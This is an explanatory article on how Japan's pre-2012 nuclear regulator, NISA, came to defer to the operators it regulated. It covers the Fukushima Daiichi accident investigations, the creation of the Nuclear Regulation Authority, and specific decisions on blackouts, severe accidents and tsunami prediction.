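# How Japan's nuclear regulator came to depend on the companies it regulated, and the reforms after Fukushima

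## Who regulated nuclear power in Japan before and after 2012

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) is the five-member commission that has regulated nuclear safety in Japan since September 2012. Its predecessor was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and had staff who knew considerably less about reactors than the companies they supervised. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, official investigators named that gap in knowledge as one reason the regulator had deferred to the companies. Japan abolished the old regulator in 2012 and has since tried to build a more independent one with more knowledgeable staff. The results are mixed, with a case of data falsification at the Hamaoka plant coming to light as recently as 2026.

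### What a nuclear regulator does

The electric utilities licensed to run Japan's nuclear plants are called operators. The operator of Fukushima Daiichi was Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Operators have the first responsibility for safety, and a regulator must make sure they fulfil it by setting standards, reviewing designs against them and inspecting the plants.

According to a recruitment briefing from the Nuclear Regulation Authority, its officials review an operator's application by reading it, questioning the operator's engineers at meetings, and pointing out gaps and contradictions. They then write an assessment, and the five commissioners decide on it. Inspectors check on site whether the plant matches what the reviewers approved and whether the operator follows its own safety rules.

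All of this depends on information that the operator supplies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that publishes nuclear safety standards, acknowledges this in its requirements for regulators. A visiting team set out those requirements in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007). Under them, reviewers must understand a plant's design and safety concepts well enough to satisfy themselves that the operator's information is accurate and sufficient, and that any new technical solution works. A regulator may hire consultants, but it still needs full-time staff who can judge the consultants' work.

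A plant's design-basis ground motion is the strongest earthquake shaking that its designers must allow for. To calculate it, the operator's engineers survey the faults and choose a model of how the ground would rupture. A reviewer with no training in seismology can confirm that the application has all its chapters, but can't judge whether the engineers chose a reasonable model or the one that led to the lowest costs, and so has to take the number on trust.

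This problem is called expertise asymmetry, meaning that a firm knows much more than its regulator about the technology and its risks. Some asymmetry is unavoidable because an operator runs its plant every day and can call on the manufacturer, so a government agency is unlikely to know as much about the details of a particular valve. The regulator doesn't need to match that knowledge, but it does need enough people who can tell a sound analysis from a bad one and notice when an analysis is missing.

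### The system before 2012

Before 2012, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy made energy policy and promoted nuclear power. The safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was created in 2001 and was formally attached to that same agency. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), which was in the Cabinet Office rather than METI, checked NISA's licensing work a second time. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), created in 2003, supported NISA by doing technical analysis and some of the inspections. The staff numbers below come from the IAEA team's 2007 visit.

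| Body | Where it sat | Main work | Staff for nuclear safety, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METI and its energy agency | Government ministry | Energy policy and promotion of nuclear power; the minister signed reactor licences | |
| NISA | Inside METI | Licence reviews, inspections, enforcement, technical standards | About 350 |
| NSC | Cabinet Office | Safety guides; second check of licence reviews | About 110 |
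| JNES | Separate public body serving NISA | Independent calculations, some inspections | About 460 |
| Operators | Private companies | Running the plants, supplying the safety case | |

A company that wanted to build a reactor first applied for a licence for the basic design. NISA reviewed the application and asked JNES to check the company's safety calculations by running its own. The file then went to the NSC for the second check, and to the Atomic Energy Commission, a separate advisory body, for an opinion on peaceful use, energy policy and finance. The minister of METI had to consider both bodies' opinions before granting the licence. The company then submitted its detailed design in parts during construction. It could not load fuel until the minister had approved its operational safety programme, the document that governs how staff run the plant.

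The IAEA team reported that the bodies involved had never reached conflicting positions on a licence, and attributed this to consensus. They might also have agreed because the second check rarely caught anything. The record of agreement alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Several bodies wrote the rules. The NSC had issued 73 guides, 18 of them for reviewing power plants, and NISA used these guides as its criteria for granting a licence. NISA drafted the more detailed technical standards, which the minister issued as ordinances, and it also endorsed standards written by professional societies such as the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers. The visiting regulators recommended that Japan clarify this division of labour and that NISA take the main responsibility for regulations and guides. No legal rules covered accidents more severe than a plant's design assumed. The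 regulator urged operators to prepare for such accidents but did not require it.

JNES staff, officials from NISA's headquarters, and NISA inspectors who lived near each plant carried out inspections. The law specified the type, frequency and timing of inspections in some detail. Resident inspectors could enter a plant at any time, but they could interview people and demand certain information only at set times. At other times, they relied in some cases on what the IAEA team called a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator.

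NISA employed some engineers and divided its staff into two groups. Its "policy makers" were career METI officials who joined the ministry after university and moved between its departments. Its "experts" joined mid-career, mainly from private industry, including reactor manufacturers and operators, and tended to stay in nuclear regulation until they retired. Government personnel rules required both groups to change jobs every two or three years, though the experts rotated within NISA. More of the technical staff worked at JNES, which had a mandate to maintain strong expertise. By 2007 only a few people had moved from NISA to JNES and nobody had moved the other way, so the officials who made the decisions and the analysts who did the calculations had separate careers.

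The operators had their own engineers and shared what they learned with one another. Their industry institute employed 60 experts and ran a database of faults and incidents. The database's members-only section included reports from the World Association of Nuclear Operators and its American counterpart. Neither NISA nor JNES could read these reports, so a Japanese utility could learn of a fault at a foreign plant from a source closed to its own regulator. This is a concrete example of the operators' advantage in expertise, though the IAEA team noted that other countries with nuclear plants shared this concern about access.

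### The accident

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. The three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators took over when the earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. Less than an hour later a tsunami came over the plant's defences and flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and without power the staff could not keep it cool. Over the following days the fuel in all three reactors melted, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in the reactor buildings. Large amounts of radioactive material escaped, and more than 100,000 people left their homes.

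### The system since 2012

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed a law in June 2012 to create the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which began work on 19 September. The NRA has a chairman and four commissioners. It is formally an external bureau of the Ministry of the Environment, but the commissioners make decisions independently of politicians. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) no longer regulates nuclear power but is still responsible for promoting it and for energy policy.

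The NRA took over the work of both NISA and the NSC, which ended the second check by an outside commission. It also took over work from other parts of government, including the regulation of research reactors and the safeguards used to check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. JNES stayed separate until 1 March 2014, when it merged into the NRA and its analysts joined the same organisation as the officials they served. The reform changed whom the staff work for more than it changed their number. The civil servants who do the daily work form the NRA Secretariat, which had 1,121 authorised posts in April 2023. NISA, the NSC and JNES together had about 920 people working on nuclear safety in 2007, so the increase is modest given the NRA's wider job.

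The Diet also revised the reactor law. The new version put all safety regulation of power reactors into one act, required preparation for severe accidents by law, and applied new requirements to plants that already had licences (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Nuclear Legislation in OECD and NEA Countries*, 2024). An existing reactor therefore cannot restart until the NRA confirms in a conformity review that it meets the 2013 standards. By September 2023, 17 reactors had the required permissions, and 12 of these were in operation.

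### Capture, and what a regulator can lack

Regulatory capture means that a regulator has come to serve the interests of the firms it regulates instead of the public. It does not require bribery or bad faith. The best-known use of the term in Japan comes from NAIIC, the independent commission that the Diet appointed to investigate the Fukushima accident. *ダイジェスト版*, a digest of NAIIC's 2012 report, traces capture back to Japan's decades of rapid growth, when politicians, officials and business pursued nuclear power together as national policy.

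A regulator can know less than the companies it regulates without being captured by them. An official who cannot check a calculation can accept it, or can hold up the plant without being able to explain why. Accepting it is usually easier, and an official who does so for years has in effect let the operator decide. But an ignorant regulator could also obstruct everything it fails to understand, which would be bad regulation but not capture. A regulator full of excellent engineers could still be captured if they all expected to work for the operators later.

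It helps, then, to separate three things that a regulator can lack: knowledge, independence, and the will to act.

The evidence conflicts on whether NISA knew enough to judge operators' claims without relying on the operators. In 2007 an IAEA team praised a recruitment and training policy that let NISA "achieve and maintain high technical competence". In 2012 NAIIC found that the regulators' expertise fell far short of what public safety required. NAIIC's finding deserves more weight, although its members had the benefit of hindsight, because the IAEA team spent six days in Japan and drew heavily on NISA's self-assessment. The IAEA describes such a visit as neither an inspection nor an audit. Even so, the team noticed that inspectors knew little about how plants operate day to day, and that job rotation made it hard for them to learn.

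An independent regulator is free from pressure by anyone with a stake in its decisions, whether the operator or another part of government. NISA's obvious problem was that it was part of METI, which also promoted nuclear power. *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011), a Japan Times article published three months after the accident, reported experts' view that the same ministry should not both promote and regulate nuclear power. It added that the IAEA had advised Japan in 2007 to secure the regulator's independence. The IAEA review team's published advice from 2007 was much milder. The team judged NISA "effectively independent" of METI's energy agency because the minister had a legal duty to put safety first, and only suggested that the legislation could make this clearer.

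Another IAEA team reviewed the NRA in January 2016 and reported that the new body had shown independence and transparency but needed to strengthen its technical competence before more plants restarted (IAEA 2016). After a further IAEA mission in early 2026, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) said the reviewers had observed "a highly independent regulator". That is the Japanese government's own summary, but it fits with the 2016 findings.

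Will is a regulator's readiness to use its knowledge and powers even when this burdens the operator and makes some trouble for the regulator. The restricted inspections are a useful example because the problem is easy to see without training in nuclear engineering. The 2007 team recommended that inspectors have the authority to inspect at any time. In 2016 Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who had assisted the new review, told reporters that the earlier mission had raised the inspection issue and Japan had never acted on it (Associated Press, 2016, *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law*). NISA is not solely to blame, because changing the system took legislation and by 2016 the NRA had been in charge for more than three years.

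In a 2012 comment reproduced by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired NAIIC, said that regulators may not excuse themselves by arguing that they lack the operators' expertise or that the operators bear the primary responsibility.

It is often hard to tell from outside whether a regulator lacks knowledge, independence or will. A regulator that lets an operator put off a costly upgrade may not understand the risk, may be under pressure from its ministry, or may not want a conflict with the operator. Each problem needs a different remedy. Hiring and training can supply knowledge, and moving the regulator out of METI can supply independence, but it is much less clear what would make a regulator willing to confront operators.

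### Key dates

- **2001:** NISA begins work inside METI.
- **2003:** JNES begins work as NISA's technical support body.
- **11 March 2011:** An earthquake and tsunami lead to three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi.
- **July 2012:** NAIIC publishes its report on 5 July. A separate investigation committee appointed by the Cabinet, under Yotaro Hatamura, publishes its final report later that month.
- **19 September 2012:** The NRA replaces NISA and the NSC.
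- **1 March 2014:** JNES merges into the NRA.

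## What the investigations found about the regulator's expertise

Four groups investigated the accident and published their findings within seventeen months of it. They disagreed about the regulator, mainly over whether NISA deferred to operators because it knew too little or for reasons that more knowledge would not have fixed. The value of the later reforms depends partly on which explanation is right, because hiring engineers helps most if NISA deferred for lack of them.

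### Who investigated, and with what evidence

The Diet passed a special law to create NAIIC, the first outside body that Japan's parliament had ever set up to investigate an accident. Kurokawa and the nine other members took office on 8 December 2011 and had about six months. They had a legal right to demand documents, which they used for 13 items. They could also ask the Diet to use its own investigative powers, but every witness they needed cooperated. NAIIC interviewed 1,167 people (counting some more than once) for over 900 hours and sent TEPCO, the regulators and others more than 2,000 requests for material. It held all 19 of its meetings in public and questioned 38 witnesses there, most of whom had held responsible posts at the time of the accident. It also received survey replies from 10,633 evacuees and heard from 2,415 people who had been working at the plant.

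The government committee, formally the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, was part of the executive branch it had to investigate. A Cabinet decision of 24 May 2011 asked it to recommend ways to limit the damage and prevent another accident, and it issued its *Final Report on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations* on 23 July 2012. It took no position on whether Japan should keep its reactors, which it called a choice for the public, and NAIIC also left energy policy alone. Its members questioned NISA section heads, JNES staff and a former NSC chairman closely about their daily work, so its account of how the regulator functioned is unusually detailed. Some of that account depends on the word of officials who had reason to blame overwork for their own failures.

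A private foundation set up the Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, which reported in February 2012. The commission had no legal power to compel testimony. In a follow-up ten years after the accident, the International House of Japan (2022) described the commission's work as "a crisis investigation rather than an accident investigation". The commission mainly studied how the country's leaders assessed and managed the emergency, so its report is less useful for understanding how NISA worked in the preceding decade.

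TEPCO carried out its own investigation of the accident. No other investigator had better access to the plant's data and staff, or more to lose. TEPCO attributed the accident to the tsunami and criticised the prime minister's office for interfering in the response. Its head of nuclear quality and safety attended a discussion of the company's report at the Atomic Energy Commission on 26 June 2012, according to the Commission's minutes. The minutes of 17 July 2012 record that Shuya Nomura, a law professor who had sat on NAIIC, told the Commission that TEPCO was in no position to complain, because its own failure to pass on information had invited the interference.

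The investigators also disagreed about what had broken the plant. TEPCO blamed the tsunami, and so did the government committee in its interim report. NAIIC would not rule out that the earthquake had already cracked a small pipe in reactor 1. It relied partly on calculations by JNES, which showed that a leak through a tiny crack could drain tens of tonnes of coolant over ten hours while hardly changing the readings of water level and pressure. Radiation prevented anyone from going in to check. Although Parliament had set up NAIIC to be independent of the operator, the commission had to use TEPCO's computer simulations for its chronology of when the fuel was exposed and began to fail.

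The IAEA published its report on the accident in 2015, when it could draw on all the earlier inquiries. It found no sign that the earthquake had damaged the plant's main safety features, which counts against NAIIC's suspicion. Its findings on regulation were closer to NAIIC's. Several bodies had shared responsibility for regulation, and it was not fully clear which of them could issue binding instructions on a safety problem without delay. The rigid inspection programme made it harder for regulators to notice new problems. The IAEA also found that people in Japan, including regulators and operators, generally assumed the plants were already safe enough.

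### How NISA came to depend on the operators

METI moved its officials to new posts every two or three years, and NISA could not exempt the jobs that required specialist knowledge of reactors. According to the government committee, the ministry wanted to see how people performed in different departments. NISA tried to bring suitable career officials back later at a higher rank, but the committee still concluded that staff had little chance to build up technical ability.

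The committee noted that rotation had a purpose. A Cabinet policy of March 2009 told ministries to give staff a variety of posts and to avoid the harm that comes from leaving one person in the same job for too long. That harm presumably includes becoming too friendly with the companies one deals with. An official who moves on after two years has little time to be won over by an operator, but also has little time to learn enough to contradict one. Rotation left officials short of expertise, which can lead to much the same deference as familiarity does.

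Nomura told the Atomic Energy Commission that the head of NISA, too, was whoever happened to get the job in the ministry's routine postings, and stayed for two years. He thought a regulator run this way could hardly avoid accepting what the operators told it.

Emergency training did not make up for the regulator's lack of expertise. NAIIC found that the government's annual nuclear drills left out severe accidents and had become an empty routine. They did not teach the officials who took part how to use the country's systems for forecasting the spread of radioactive material.

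NISA also had few nuclear safety staff. It opened in 2001 with 625 employees, but it also regulated industrial safety, including petrochemical plants and gas appliances. According to the government committee, about 260 people worked on nuclear safety, up from about 140 before the reorganisation. About 100 of the 260 lived near the plants as inspectors and emergency officers, leaving about 160 for all other nuclear safety work. Most of the mid-career recruits were engineers from nuclear manufacturers or members of the Self-Defence Forces who knew about disaster response. Much of the technical knowledge that NISA brought in therefore came from companies that supplied the operators, and NISA probably had few other places in Japan to find it.

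NISA then spent most of the decade reacting to events. A scandal over falsified inspection records at TEPCO broke in 2002, a pipe burst at the Mihama plant in 2004, and an earthquake shut down the Onagawa reactors in 2005. In 2006 NISA ordered operators to recheck every plant against new earthquake guidelines. In July 2007 another earthquake caused a fire at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. Each time, officials ordered an investigation, assessed the operator's answer, sometimes changed the rules, and explained themselves to the people living nearby. Work without a deadline stopped, and a NISA panel on using risk calculations in regulation did not meet from November 2006 to September 2010. Nobody assessed the overall risk to plants from fires, volcanoes, landslides and other outside events.

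In 2007 the visiting IAEA team suggested that NISA consider different lengths and patterns of rotation, especially for senior managers. The IAEA was due to return in February 2010 to review NISA's progress on this and its other points, but in November 2009 NISA asked to postpone the visit. Two officials responsible told the government committee that dealing with the 2007 earthquake had taken up their time and that they had made no progress on some points. NISA had still not invited the team back when the tsunami struck.

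NISA's handling of ten-yearly safety reviews shows how a lack of time weakened its technical judgement. In these reviews, an operator looks back over the safety of a reactor. They used to include a probabilistic safety assessment, which calculates how likely various chains of failures are to damage the reactor core, and NISA had outside experts examine it. After the 2002 scandal, NISA made the reviews compulsory but left the probabilistic assessment voluntary and stopped collecting it. Resident inspectors took over, checking that the operator had planned the review and followed the procedure. One NISA official told the committee about worrying that the state would no longer look directly at the calculations. Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired the panel that advised on the reform, said NISA was so busy restoring public trust in its inspections that these assessments were not a priority.

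NISA could turn to JNES for calculations. When Hokkaido Electric submitted its accident plans for a new reactor at Tomari, NISA had JNES do a separate risk assessment and compared it with the company's, which was a real check on the operator. However, NISA did not reliably learn what JNES knew. JNES staff and two university professors took leading roles in writing an IAEA guide on flood hazards, and a 2010 draft recommended waterproofing and other backup protection for plants. The government committee found no evidence that NISA had chosen to contribute to the guide. A JNES official told the committee that nobody at JNES or NISA had paid attention to those passages.

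The operators filled some of the remaining gap in expertise through their industry association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. NAIIC found that regulators asked operators what they wanted before introducing a rule, and that they uncritically accepted a regulatory model the federation proposed. In the early 1990s the NSC had operators write its reasons why planning for a long blackout was unnecessary. Nomura told the Atomic Energy Commission that the federation agreed on its arguments in advance, that members of official committees then repeated them almost word for word as if discussing them for the first time, and that the committees adopted them as their conclusions. Finished, technically competent text is useful to a regulator with few specialists and little time, and officials who rejected it would have had to write their own.

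Inspections had the same weakness. The government had given JNES the job of supplying the expertise that NISA lacked, but press reports in 2011 disclosed that JNES inspection documents reproduced text supplied by the companies under inspection. A company that drafts the inspection document can influence what the inspector looks at, and an inspector who starts from that draft is unlikely to think of a test the company left out. The copied text does not prove that inspectors missed faults, and using an operator's description of its own equipment is not necessarily improper, since the operator knows the equipment best.

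### Too little knowledge, too little time, or capture

NAIIC gave several reasons why regulators had resisted stricter safety rules. The operators knew more than the regulators, the regulators feared losing lawsuits over plants they had already declared safe, and NISA was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power. Of these problems, training could have helped only with the gap in knowledge.

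NAIIC's evidence suggests that NISA's lack of expertise was only part of the problem, and perhaps not the main part. NAIIC found that by 2006 both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami higher than the site of Fukushima Daiichi would cut off all its power, yet NISA gave TEPCO no clear instruction. NISA also had information about measures that the American regulator had ordered after the attacks of September 2001 to prepare plants for a total loss of power, but did not pass it on to the operators. Better-trained officials might have argued more confidently with TEPCO, but NISA's officials already knew of the danger.

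NAIIC emphasised the relationship between the regulators and TEPCO. TEPCO, which drew its strength from its close ties with METI, used its advantage in information to press for delays and softer standards. The regulators had their own reason to avoid admitting that a plant needed strengthening, since it would have meant admitting that earlier approvals were wrong. NAIIC described the result as a reversal, with the regulated company in effect directing the regulator. It refused to attribute this to the competence of particular people, and warned that new staff or a new name would not prevent another accident if the organisations stayed the same. This explanation fits a pattern that lasted through many changes of personnel, but it does little to explain why particular officials who knew of a danger did nothing.

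The government committee portrayed the regulator as mostly overstretched. It pointed to NISA's mixed duties, the ministry's personnel rules, the shortage of staff for long-term work and the lack of time for exchanges with foreign regulators. It described the NSC in similar terms. The NSC had five members and about 100 staff, and spent much of its time checking NISA's responses to the latest incident. It took more than five years to revise its earthquake guidelines, and twice began revising its guidelines on where to build reactors but never finished.

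The two investigations nearly contradicted each other on NISA's independence. The government committee accepted that NISA could be called independent in practice because the NSC checked its work, and it worried that this double system was inefficient because NISA waited for the NSC to write guidelines. NAIIC considered NISA independent in name only. NAIIC's view is more convincing given its evidence about the NSC, since a second check adds little if the body doing it also takes its reasoning from operators.

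Overload explains a good deal, and some of the evidence for it, such as the four-year pause and the postponed IAEA visit, consists of dated events rather than anyone's excuses. But it cannot explain cases in which NISA put effort into stopping something. In 2006 the NSC wanted to bring Japan's emergency planning into line with international practice, under which people close to a plant leave according to set steps as its condition worsens. NISA objected because it thought the change would alarm residents and feared that this would hurt a programme to use recycled plutonium fuel in ordinary reactors. It had the staff and knowledge to understand the proposal, but was protecting a policy of the ministry it belonged to.

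The two accounts are more compatible than the commissions' tone suggests. Officials with no time and little training will tend to use an operator's draft, and a ministry that wants reactors running has no strong reason to give them more time or training. If so, the lack of expertise was partly a result of capture as well as a cause of it, and extra staff would help only if the incentive to defer to operators were also removed.

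### The argument about Japanese culture

Kurokawa offered a much broader explanation in his message at the front of NAIIC's report. In the English version he called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan", and the Japanese foreword has a similar theme. He traced regulatory capture to nearly fifty years of one-party rule, the hiring of graduates in a single annual batch, promotion by seniority, and lifetime employment. He argued that officials and managers who rose this way came to put following precedent and protecting their organisation ahead of protecting the public, and that most Japanese people took the arrangement for granted.

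In *What is the Background of Fukushima Daiichi Accident?*, Toshiro Kitamura, who worked at the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, thought the phrase was apt. He argued that the accident had unique causes with deep roots in Japanese society.

The phrase also drew objections, some of them raised when Nomura met the Atomic Energy Commission. Its deputy chairman, Tatsujiro Suzuki, remarked that the English text seemed to make a wider claim about Japanese organisations than the Japanese text did. Nomura said foreign critics had asked whether blaming Japan implied that such accidents could not happen elsewhere. He thought this was the wrong conclusion, because regulatory capture occurs all over the world and can have a Japanese background in Japan. He conceded that the investigating commission had not gathered facts to support the cultural argument, which is why it appears only in the chairman's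 message.

The 900 hours of interviews support NAIIC's findings about the federation, the lawsuits and METI far more strongly than they support the chairman's view of the national character. The cultural claim is also hard to test, because almost any behaviour by a Japanese official can be made to fit it. The useful part of the claim is about careers. Hiring in batches and promotion by seniority are personnel rules, which a government can change without changing a culture. These rules also relate directly to the government committee's findings about two-year postings.

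The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) named the lack of a strong nuclear safety culture as an important contributing factor to the accident. It applied the term to organisations that regulate reactors as well as those that run them. The committee also drew lessons about safety culture for the United States, although it had not been explicitly asked to examine the subject.

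### Whether better managers would have been enough

While the government was considering a nuclear safety agency under the Ministry of the Environment, some specialists doubted that Japan needed a new agency. Toshio Morimoto, who worked for a consulting firm, and Tetsuo Sawada, of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, argued in *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* that changing the regulator's form was not urgent. They thought the regulator urgently needed to improve from within, above all in the expertise of its senior managers.

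Morimoto and Sawada have a good point, because senior managers decide which problems get staff and deal directly with an operator's executives when a costly decision comes up. A junior engineer who finds an error in a calculation can do little if their superior doesn't see why it matters. At NISA that superior was often a generalist with a year left in the post. Their argument is also a caution against relying on reorganization, since a government can move an agency from one ministry to another in months and then announce that it has solved the problem. NAIIC gave the same warning about changing names.

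The NSC's inaction is harder to attribute to a lack of expertise. Its chairman during the Tomari review, Atsuyuki Suzuki, was a nuclear engineer. In October 2008 the NSC met once with four outside experts to discuss the accident plans for the new reactor. The experts raised six issues for the future, including the need to plan for accidents that begin with a large earthquake. A NISA official told one of them that NISA knew about this need but considered it a long-term matter. The NSC received the experts' comments in January 2009, but the government committee found no sign that it pursued them further. Suzuki told the committee that no other new reactors were planned at the time and that everyone was busy with the earthquake rechecks. He also said that introducing full accident planning in Japan would have been an enormous task, partly because operators found it hard to change a design after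 promising it to local residents.

Suzuki and Kondo both understood the technical question well. Kondo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, led the NSC's work on safety goals, meaning an agreed answer to how safe is safe enough. He told the committee that the discussion had disappeared after an interim report in 2003, and that he did not understand why. These leaders had the expertise to see what was missing, but they lacked the staff to do the work, and the NSC was unwilling to impose it on operators.

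Morimoto and Sawada were probably right that the quality of managers mattered more than the agency's position within the government. They were less clearly right that reorganisation could wait, because METI's personnel rules put short-term generalists in charge of NISA, and NISA probably could not have escaped those rules while it remained in METI.

### Recommendation 5

NAIIC made seven recommendations in July 2012. The fifth set out what a new regulator should be like, and it is the best available standard for judging the NRA, because it came from outside the government and at a time when nobody knew how the NRA would turn out. It has five parts:

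- The regulator should be independent of the bodies in government that promote nuclear power, of the operators and of politics.
- It should disclose how it reaches decisions, keep operators and other interested parties out of them, and report regularly to the Diet. It should keep minutes of its dealings with promoters, operators and politicians, and normally publish them. An outside body should draw up a list of candidates for commissioner, from which the Diet makes the final choice.
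- It should have expert staff with a sense of responsibility for the work.
- It should bring the scattered functions of nuclear regulation together, especially for emergencies.
- It should keep changing as knowledge advances, with the Diet watching over the process.

On expertise, NAIIC made three demands. The regulator should quickly bring its staff up to a standard respected anywhere in the world, through recruitment, training and exchanges with other countries. It should have an advisory body that includes foreign experts to advise on its management, staffing and direction. It should also apply a no-return rule from the start and without exceptions, so that officials who join it cannot go back to the ministries that promote nuclear power. NAIIC placed this rule under expertise and responsibility, not independence, because it wanted to build the organisation around people committed to the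 job rather than officials waiting for their next posting. The law the Diet had passed the previous month already allowed exceptions to the rule.

Some of these demands are easier to check than others. Anyone can count the officials who return to METI, but judging whether a reviewer has reached world standard is much harder, and NAIIC did not define that standard. NAIIC had decided at the outset to leave the detailed design of institutions to the government, so its recommendation contains no staff numbers, qualifications or deadlines. It also does not specify how long an official should stay in one job, although two-year postings were among the clearest causes of NISA's weakness. An agency could follow the no-return rule and still rotate its staff internally too quickly for any of them to learn to review a reactor.

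The government has published its own account of its response to each part of Recommendation 5. On expertise, the Cabinet Office says the NRA has hired people with practical experience, opened a training centre in March 2014 and posted staff to international organisations. These steps do not show how well NRA staff can now judge an operator's analysis. The NRA's independence is still disputed. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement the anti-nuclear campaign group issued in January, quoted the first part of Recommendation 5 and questioned whether the NRA was independent enough of the operators.

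## Safety decisions in which the regulator deferred to operators

Between 1990 and 2011, Japan's regulators made four decisions that left Fukushima Daiichi badly prepared to lose its electricity. They allowed designers to ignore the possibility of a long blackout and let operators decide how to prepare for severe accidents. They let TEPCO put off its response to a tsunami warning. They also learned of American measures for running a badly damaged plant but did not require similar ones in Japan. The regulators relied on operators much more in some of these cases than in others, which helps in judging how much of the failure came from a lack of expertise.

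### Ruling out a long blackout

In a blackout, when a plant has lost both the grid and its diesel generators, batteries can run the instruments and some valves for a few hours. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began requiring every plant to show how long it could cope with a blackout. Japan's NSC required less in its August 1990 design guide. A plant had to survive a short blackout, but its designers did not have to consider a long one, because the NSC expected crews to restore the power lines or repair the generators in time.

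The NSC confirmed this position in 1993, arguing that a total loss of power was unlikely and that Japanese plants could already withstand one well enough. NAIIC found that operators had written this reasoning for the NSC. Some reliance on operators was unavoidable, since they held the records of how often their power lines and generators failed. But the NSC asked them to explain why a long blackout did not deserve attention, rather than asking whether it did.

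An argument from low probability is weak if it wrongly assumes that failures are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant loses grid power for a long time once in 100 years, and each of its two diesel generators fails to start once in 100 attempts. If these failures are independent, a long blackout should happen about once in a million years (100 × 100 × 100). But if a single event can disable everything, a blackout is about as likely as that event, and better data on the generators won't change that estimate.

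A reviewer could have seen from Fukushima Daiichi's layout that a single event might disable several parts of its power supply at once. All of unit 1's main switchgear, both ordinary and emergency, was on the ground floor of the turbine building. Unit 3's switchgear and emergency generators were in neighbouring basements. The site's seven transmission lines ran on only three rows of pylons.

In March 2011 the earthquake cut every external power line to Fukushima Daiichi, and the tsunami left only one emergency generator working on the site, at unit 6. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their batteries. By TEPCO's simulation, the fuel in unit 1 began to be damaged at about 18:50, little more than three hours after the largest wave. A stricter rule on blackouts might not have saved unit 1, because the usual analysis of a blackout assumes that the batteries work. But it would at least have made the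 operator and the regulator examine what could cause a blackout and how long it might last.

### Leaving severe accidents to the operators

After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, other countries began preparing for accidents worse than those a plant's design allowed for. In 1991 a panel of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) concluded that safety rules should not prescribe such preparation, known as accident management, because it depended on the operator's own technical ability and had to be flexible. In March 1992 the panel assigned long blackouts, which plant designers could already ignore, to accident management as well, leaving operators to deal with them voluntarily.

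People who took part in these discussions told the government committee that fear of lawsuits was one reason for not making the measures compulsory. The government had defended reactor licences in court by arguing that the existing rules already made the plants safe, and compulsory measures would have weakened that argument.

Some also thought the risk was too low to need any action. Trial calculations put it at around one in a million per reactor per year, compared with international targets of one in 10,000 for existing reactors and one in 100,000 for new ones. But Japan's planning for severe accidents covered only causes inside the plant, such as faulty equipment and staff mistakes, and risk calculations in Japan at the time generally had the same limit. If these calculations did too, they left out earthquakes and tsunamis, and the comparison with the targets meant much less than it appeared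 to.

NAIIC pointed out that under the voluntary approach, operators did not have to build their severe-accident equipment to the standard of the ordinary safety systems. That equipment was therefore likely to fail before the systems it was meant to replace.

The IAEA recommends five layers of protection for nuclear plants. The first three prevent faults, control them, and cope with the accidents a plant's designers have planned for. The other two limit the damage from a severe accident and protect people outside the plant. NSC members acknowledged to NAIIC that Japan had covered only the first three, and that they had known this and let it continue.

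Around 2010 the regulators began to move towards binding rules, following practice abroad. The Federation of Electric Power Companies lobbied them, repeatedly seeking rules that would not cause operators trouble in lawsuits or force changes to existing reactors that would reduce their running time. TEPCO had the same concerns. The regulators were also worried about lawsuits, so the operators did not need to deceive them or overwhelm them with technical detail on this subject.

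No binding rules were in place when the tsunami came. TEPCO's emergency procedures relied on instruments that no longer had power. Staff trying to vent the reactors (release steam to lower the pressure) had to work out the route by torchlight from inadequate drawings. Unit 1 had a cooling device that could work without pumps, but the crew had too little training and no manual for using it in these conditions. NAIIC declined to blame the crew for this.

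### The industry's method for predicting tsunamis

TEPCO applied for licences for its six reactors between 1966 and 1972, before computer simulation of tsunamis was common. It assumed a tsunami height of 3.122 metres, the highest level recorded at the nearby port of Onahama during the 1960 tsunami from Chile. This and the other heights below are measured from the port's reference level. TEPCO put the emergency seawater pumps on ground 4 metres high and the main buildings of units 1 to 4 on ground 10 metres high.

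In 1993 a tsunami devastated the island of Okushiri, off Hokkaido. Government guidance then changed, and from 1997 it advised coastal planners to compare the largest tsunami on record with the largest that current science suggested, and to prepare for the larger. The power companies began joint research on a method for nuclear plants, and in 1999 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, a professional body, set up a group to standardise it.

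According to the government committee's interim report, this group's work grew out of the industry's voluntary research, and no regulator had asked for it. The members were academics and power company researchers, and staff of TEPCO and the industry's research institute prepared the papers for meetings.

The society published its method in February 2002. An engineer using it works through these steps:

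1. Choose past tsunamis for which reliable records of the water's height exist.
2. Build a model of the fault that reproduces those heights.
3. Vary the fault's position, angle and other features within reasonable limits, and simulate the tsunami each time.
4. Take the worst result for the site and add the tide.

The method gave tsunami heights that averaged about twice the highest recorded ones, which looked cautious. But it started from written records, so it left out any huge tsunami that predated them. The society's document contained no warning about this limit.

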